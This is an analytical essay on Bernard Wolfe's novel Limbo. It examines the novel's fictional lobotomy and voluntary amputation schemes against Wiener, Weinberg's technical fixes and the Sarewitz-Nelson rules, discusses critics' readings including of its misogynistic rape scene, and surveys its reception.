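The Mandunji were already practising Mandunga, their form of lobotomy, when Martine arrived. Hayles explains that they used it to quiet the "tonus", or tension, of antisocial people. Martine reasoned that the islanders would operate anyway, and that people would die of infections and botched cuts unless he did it properly. He also used the operations to map which parts of the brain did what.

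However deeply Martine cut, he could not remove aggression alone. Patients who lost it also lost their sexual feeling and creativity. He concluded that human drives come in hyphenated pairs, such as creative-destructive and peaceful-aggressive, and that no surgeon can remove one half and leave the other.

On this theory, aggression is hard to cure by surgery. Mandunga reaches the drive in the brain but removes too much else with it, leaving patients docile and diminished. Amputation doesn't reach the drive at all, so the vol-amp still wants whatever he wanted before and only needs new equipment to pursue it. The men of the Inland Strip are as competitive as ever.

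Wolfe hints that Immob dulls sexual feeling as well. Soon after reaching the Strip, Martine looks down at a balcony where a young woman is trying to interest a quadro-amp who is reading a book. When she starts to take off his pros, he pushes her away and goes on reading, though he may simply be absorbed in the book.

In a 1972 study of Wolfe, quoted by Ryder, the critic Carolyn Geduld says the novel is about "society's neurotic denial of ambivalence". Ambivalence means loving and hating the same thing at once, and both operations are attempts to keep the love and remove the hate. Bukatman finds another motive, a wish to come closer to the "immobile perfections" of a machine. The two readings fit together well because a machine has no mixed feelings.

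### Lobotomy outside the novel

Lobotomy was respectable medicine when Wolfe was writing. The Portuguese neurologist António Egas Moniz had shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. Wiener opposed it, although Hayles notes that the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie and many others were endorsing it at the time. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener suggested that the operation was popular partly because it made patients easier to look after, and added that killing them would make their care easier still.

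Wiener also wrote a short story about lobotomy, "The Brain", which appeared in 1950 under the name "W. Norbert". A doctor has to perform emergency surgery on a gangster whose hit-and-run accident killed the doctor's wife and left their child with severe brain damage. During the operation, the doctor secretly lobotomizes the gangster, who becomes too stupid to escape capture. Hayles thinks Wolfe may have known the story.

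Wiener's gangster becomes a less competent man rather than a better one, which is a simpler account of lobotomy than Martine's. Real lobotomies often left patients apathetic, but surgeons were cutting connections to a large part of the brain they barely understood. Such crude damage could remove two drives at once even if they were separable. Martine is supposed to be a more careful surgeon, but Wolfe invented both the surgery and its results. The theory of paired drives could still be true, but *Limbo* offers no evidence for it.

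The theory would also explain less than Martine needs it to. Aggression explains a fist fight much better than an air raid. Babyface killed an enormous number of people on a machine's orders, and he need not have been angry with any of them. If the war depended on obedience, as Martine's own phrase "little robot brains" implies, most of it would still have happened without anyone's anger.

According to Griffin, Martine also decides that tampering with the masochistic impulse, whether by amputation or by lobotomy, is itself the worst form of masochism. This may well explain why men volunteer, but a cure can work even when people take it for a bad reason. For example, people who take up running because they dislike themselves can still get fit.

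### Immob without artificial limbs

Proietti argues that Immob fails by its own standards because it repeats the attitudes it claims to have left behind. That criticism fits the Pro-pros. But the Anti-pros refuse artificial limbs, and Wolfe never lets them govern, so the war is little evidence of what would have happened if both countries had lived without them, as Tom did.

The Anti-pros would probably have failed too, for reasons that appear in the novel but not in Wolfe's argument. Women would still have had their arms and legs, and men without limbs could still have directed a war. The Anti-pros preach through microphones, and a general could give orders the same way. Two computers ran the war of 1972 through printed instructions. Cheating would also become easier as disarmament became more complete. A few hundred soldiers with ordinary arms and legs might be enough to defeat a country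 whose men were in baby carriages.

Martine seems right that Immob cannot end war, but the practical case for this is much stronger than the psychological one and doesn't require a theory of human drives.

### Weinberg's defence of technical fixes

In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, published fourteen years after *Limbo*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1966) defended the kind of remedy Wolfe had mocked. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. He argued that social problems exist because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, and that persuading each of them to change is slow and often hopeless. A device might get round the problem with far fewer decisions, as when a safer car protects a driver who is still drunk.

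Weinberg's most revealing example is the intrauterine device (IUD). The contraceptive pill works only if a woman stays motivated from day to day, whereas an IUD requires her to decide once. By this standard, the Anti-pros understood amputation well. The Pro-pros made it depend on daily motivation, as the pill does, because a man with detachable arms has to choose peace again each day.

However, Immob does not meet Weinberg's standard that a good fix accepts people's shortcomings and works around them. In his view, if Californians want green lawns and swimming pools, engineers should find more water, perhaps by desalinating seawater, instead of lecturing them about thrift. Immob asks young men to give up their arms and legs for the good of mankind, and it needs slogans, lecturers and a sacred text to persuade them. Weinberg called such persuasion "social engineering" and proposed technical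 fixes to reduce the need for it.

Weinberg called the hydrogen bomb the "nearest thing to a Quick Technological Fix" for war. It makes a large war too frightening to start by relying on people's existing wish to stay alive, without making them any kinder. The war in *Limbo* is a difficult case for this view because both sides have nuclear weapons and use them. But they have also handed command to computers that, as Ryder observed, do nothing to protect themselves. Deterrence can hardly restrain a commander that has no fear of death. Wolfe's war is therefore a better argument against putting such computers in command than against deterrence between people who fear death.

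Weinberg admitted that the peace imposed by the bomb was "metastable", meaning it would last only until something disturbed it enough. An aggressor still had a large advantage, and poor countries would not accept their poverty for ever. He proposed to stabilise this peace with civil defence and with nuclear plants that would desalinate seawater for dry countries. This may make a reader of *Limbo* uneasy, because the pros were also a fix for an earlier fix.

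He wrote that technical fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and that "Technology will never replace social engineering", but they can give people more time to find a solution. Immob may have done this, since the two blocs went nearly eighteen years without another war. However, they had also just wrecked most of each other's territory, which might have prevented another war anyway. They used the time to build better limbs instead of agreeing on how to share columbium.

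### Sarewitz and Nelson's rules

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy and innovation, published three rules in *Nature* for judging where a technical fix is likely to succeed. They compared vaccination with the teaching of reading, according to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. Vaccines have improved for two centuries and reliably prevent disease, but after a century of research no method of teaching reading has won lasting acceptance.

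As Hill words it in *Three rules for technological fixes*, one of the rules is that a technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine contains most of what is needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Amputating an arm does very little to prevent a war, because it only stops that person from firing a rifle, and everything else depends on what other people do.

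Sarewitz and Nelson also require results that people can judge by fairly clear and uncontroversial standards. Immob can count amputations but not the wars it has prevented. If the chance of war were one in twenty each year and amputation had no effect, there would still be about a four in ten chance of eighteen years without war. Doctors can compare thousands of vaccinated children with thousands of unvaccinated ones. Immob has only two countries to compare, and amputation is widespread in both, so neither shows what would have happened without it.

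Their remaining rule is that research helps most when it improves a standard technology that already exists, as with the vaccine. Immob's standard technology is the socket and the limb that snaps into it, and its engineers improve it brilliantly, but better limbs bring nobody closer to peace.

Mandunga does better than Immob in this comparison because it acts directly on the aggressive person's brain, and the neighbours can see whether he still attacks them. But the rules cover only whether a fix will solve the problem, not what else the patient might lose. That loss is the strongest reason to reject Mandunga, whether or not one accepts the theory that all drives come in pairs.

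The rules are better treated as rough guides than as laws. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe the original version as a broad heuristic with advantages and disadvantages. In Arizona State University's account, Sarewitz says only that research that doesn't meet the rules has a significant chance of failure and should not be expected to solve a social problem soon. This is a good reason to expect Immob to fail, but it doesn't establish Martine's view that such a cure must fail because of what human beings are.

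### Learning to take a joke

As the Strip's capital collapses, Martine heads back to the island with Theo, hoping to stop soldiers who want his notes on lobotomy. According to Griffin, Martine now believes that only self-knowledge and willpower can restrain the masochistic impulse. He ended his wartime notebook with a huge "NO" and ends his new one with an equally emphatic "YES", accepting both halves of each pair of opposites in human nature. Hayles points out that his mother's maiden name was Noyes.

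In a passage Proietti quotes, Martine writes, "Everybody has his own built-in steamroller." Martine thinks a new kind of identity might lie in admitting this. He decides to teach the islanders humour and emotion, including "unfunctional" laughing and weeping. His son Rambo calls for an end to lobotomies and suggests that everyone needs to learn to understand jokes.

This proposal has some merit. Immob began with a joke that Helder missed. Getting an ironic joke requires holding two meanings in mind at once, and someone who can do that may also find it easier to admit to loving and hating the same people. But a sense of humour doesn't make anyone peaceful. Vishinu parodies the Strip's reasoning rather well in his speech at the Games, then has the Strip's officials shot.

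Martine's example doesn't make a good case for self-knowledge either. He kept performing Mandunga despite his misgivings about it. Ryder compares this to Martine's work as a surgeon in the war. In both places, Martine served a system he disliked and made it run more smoothly. Ryder also grants that Martine had no good alternative, since refusing to operate would have left the islanders to die from worse surgery.

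Force of will depends a great deal on what a person would lose by refusing. Ryder makes a similar point about drone operators, who have little reason to refuse. Their employers pay them to kill, and there are few ways to measure their success apart from hours logged and targets killed. When Martine refused to go on fighting, he was able to steal a plane, and he found an unmapped island.

Proietti objects that only the islanders get a new start. The vol-amps cannot get their old bodies back, and on the island a white leader remains firmly in charge. Wolfe also ends the novel before showing whether the lessons work, and by then their most enthusiastic pupil is the teacher's son. Weinberg's complaint about social engineering, that it requires a great many people to change their minds, also applies to Martine's plan.

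### Neen

Martine's self-knowledge fails most badly with women. In the Inland Strip, women take the lead in sex with men who have removed their limbs and lie still. Neen, an artist visiting from the East Union, seduces Martine and expects him to lie still too. He feels unmanned by her and rapes her in revenge. The narration presents her as enjoying it in spite of herself.

Hayles attributes the scene to Wolfe's misogyny and to the influence of Bergler, who held that only vaginal orgasms, with the man on top, were normal for women. Martine calls every woman he sleeps with frigid, except Ooda, his wife on the island. He never considers that his own behaviour or his ideas about women might be the problem.

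The rape also weakens the novel's theory. If aggression and sexual feeling are inseparable, a man can tell himself that sexual violence comes with desire, and Martine has good reason to want to believe this. Proietti describes the rape as the narrator's "solution" to a world in which gender roles have become uncertain. If Wolfe largely shares his hero's view of women, as Hayles suggests, it is hard to see the scene as a deliberate exposure of Martine's self-deception.

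Hayles describes Immob as an adolescent male fantasy. A vol-amp is a superman with his pros on, but when he takes them off for sex he becomes a baby who needs a woman to look after him. She connects this to Bergler's idea that a boy's earliest injury is discovering that he and his mother are separate. Amputation lets a man return to a time when somebody else met all his needs, which would explain the baby carriages. It would also mean that many men join Immob for reasons that have little to do with war.

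She still finds the novel brilliant as well as frustrating, partly because its drawings undercut its narrator. One of them apparently shows Rosemary, the nurse whom Helder raped, holding a huge hypodermic needle, with three artificial legs growing from each nipple. The woman in the drawing has more pros than any man, although the story forbids women to wear them.

### Reviewers and admirers

When Boucher and McComas reviewed *Limbo* in 1953, they called its theme "symbolically interesting" but complained that Wolfe never developed it "with consistent or convincing details". That is true of the brain surgery and of the computer war, which stops because one player has left the board. The complaint is less fair to the prosthetic limbs. Wolfe's satire is most persuasive there because he worked out how they attach, why they malfunction, what they are made of and who profits from them.

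Other early reviewers were kinder. In *Astounding Science Fiction*, P. Schuyler Miller called *Limbo* a "colossus of a novel" but disliked its "endless talk". In Britain, The Spectator's *Such People in It* (1953) called it a "quite remarkable book" and treated Martine as an American Ulysses.

The novel's reputation grew later, though readers can admire it without accepting Martine's theory of paired drives. David Pringle included it in *Science Fiction: The 100 Best Novels*, and the critic David Samuelson, whom Hayles cites, ranks it with *Brave New World* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* among the century's great dystopias. J. G. Ballard said that it encouraged him to start writing fiction, and according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction he more than once called it the greatest American science-fiction novel. The encyclopedia suggests that he admired its treatment of masochism, and perhaps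 its attack on the assumptions of science fiction. Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (24)*, calls the novel "a tedious, aggravating work of genius".
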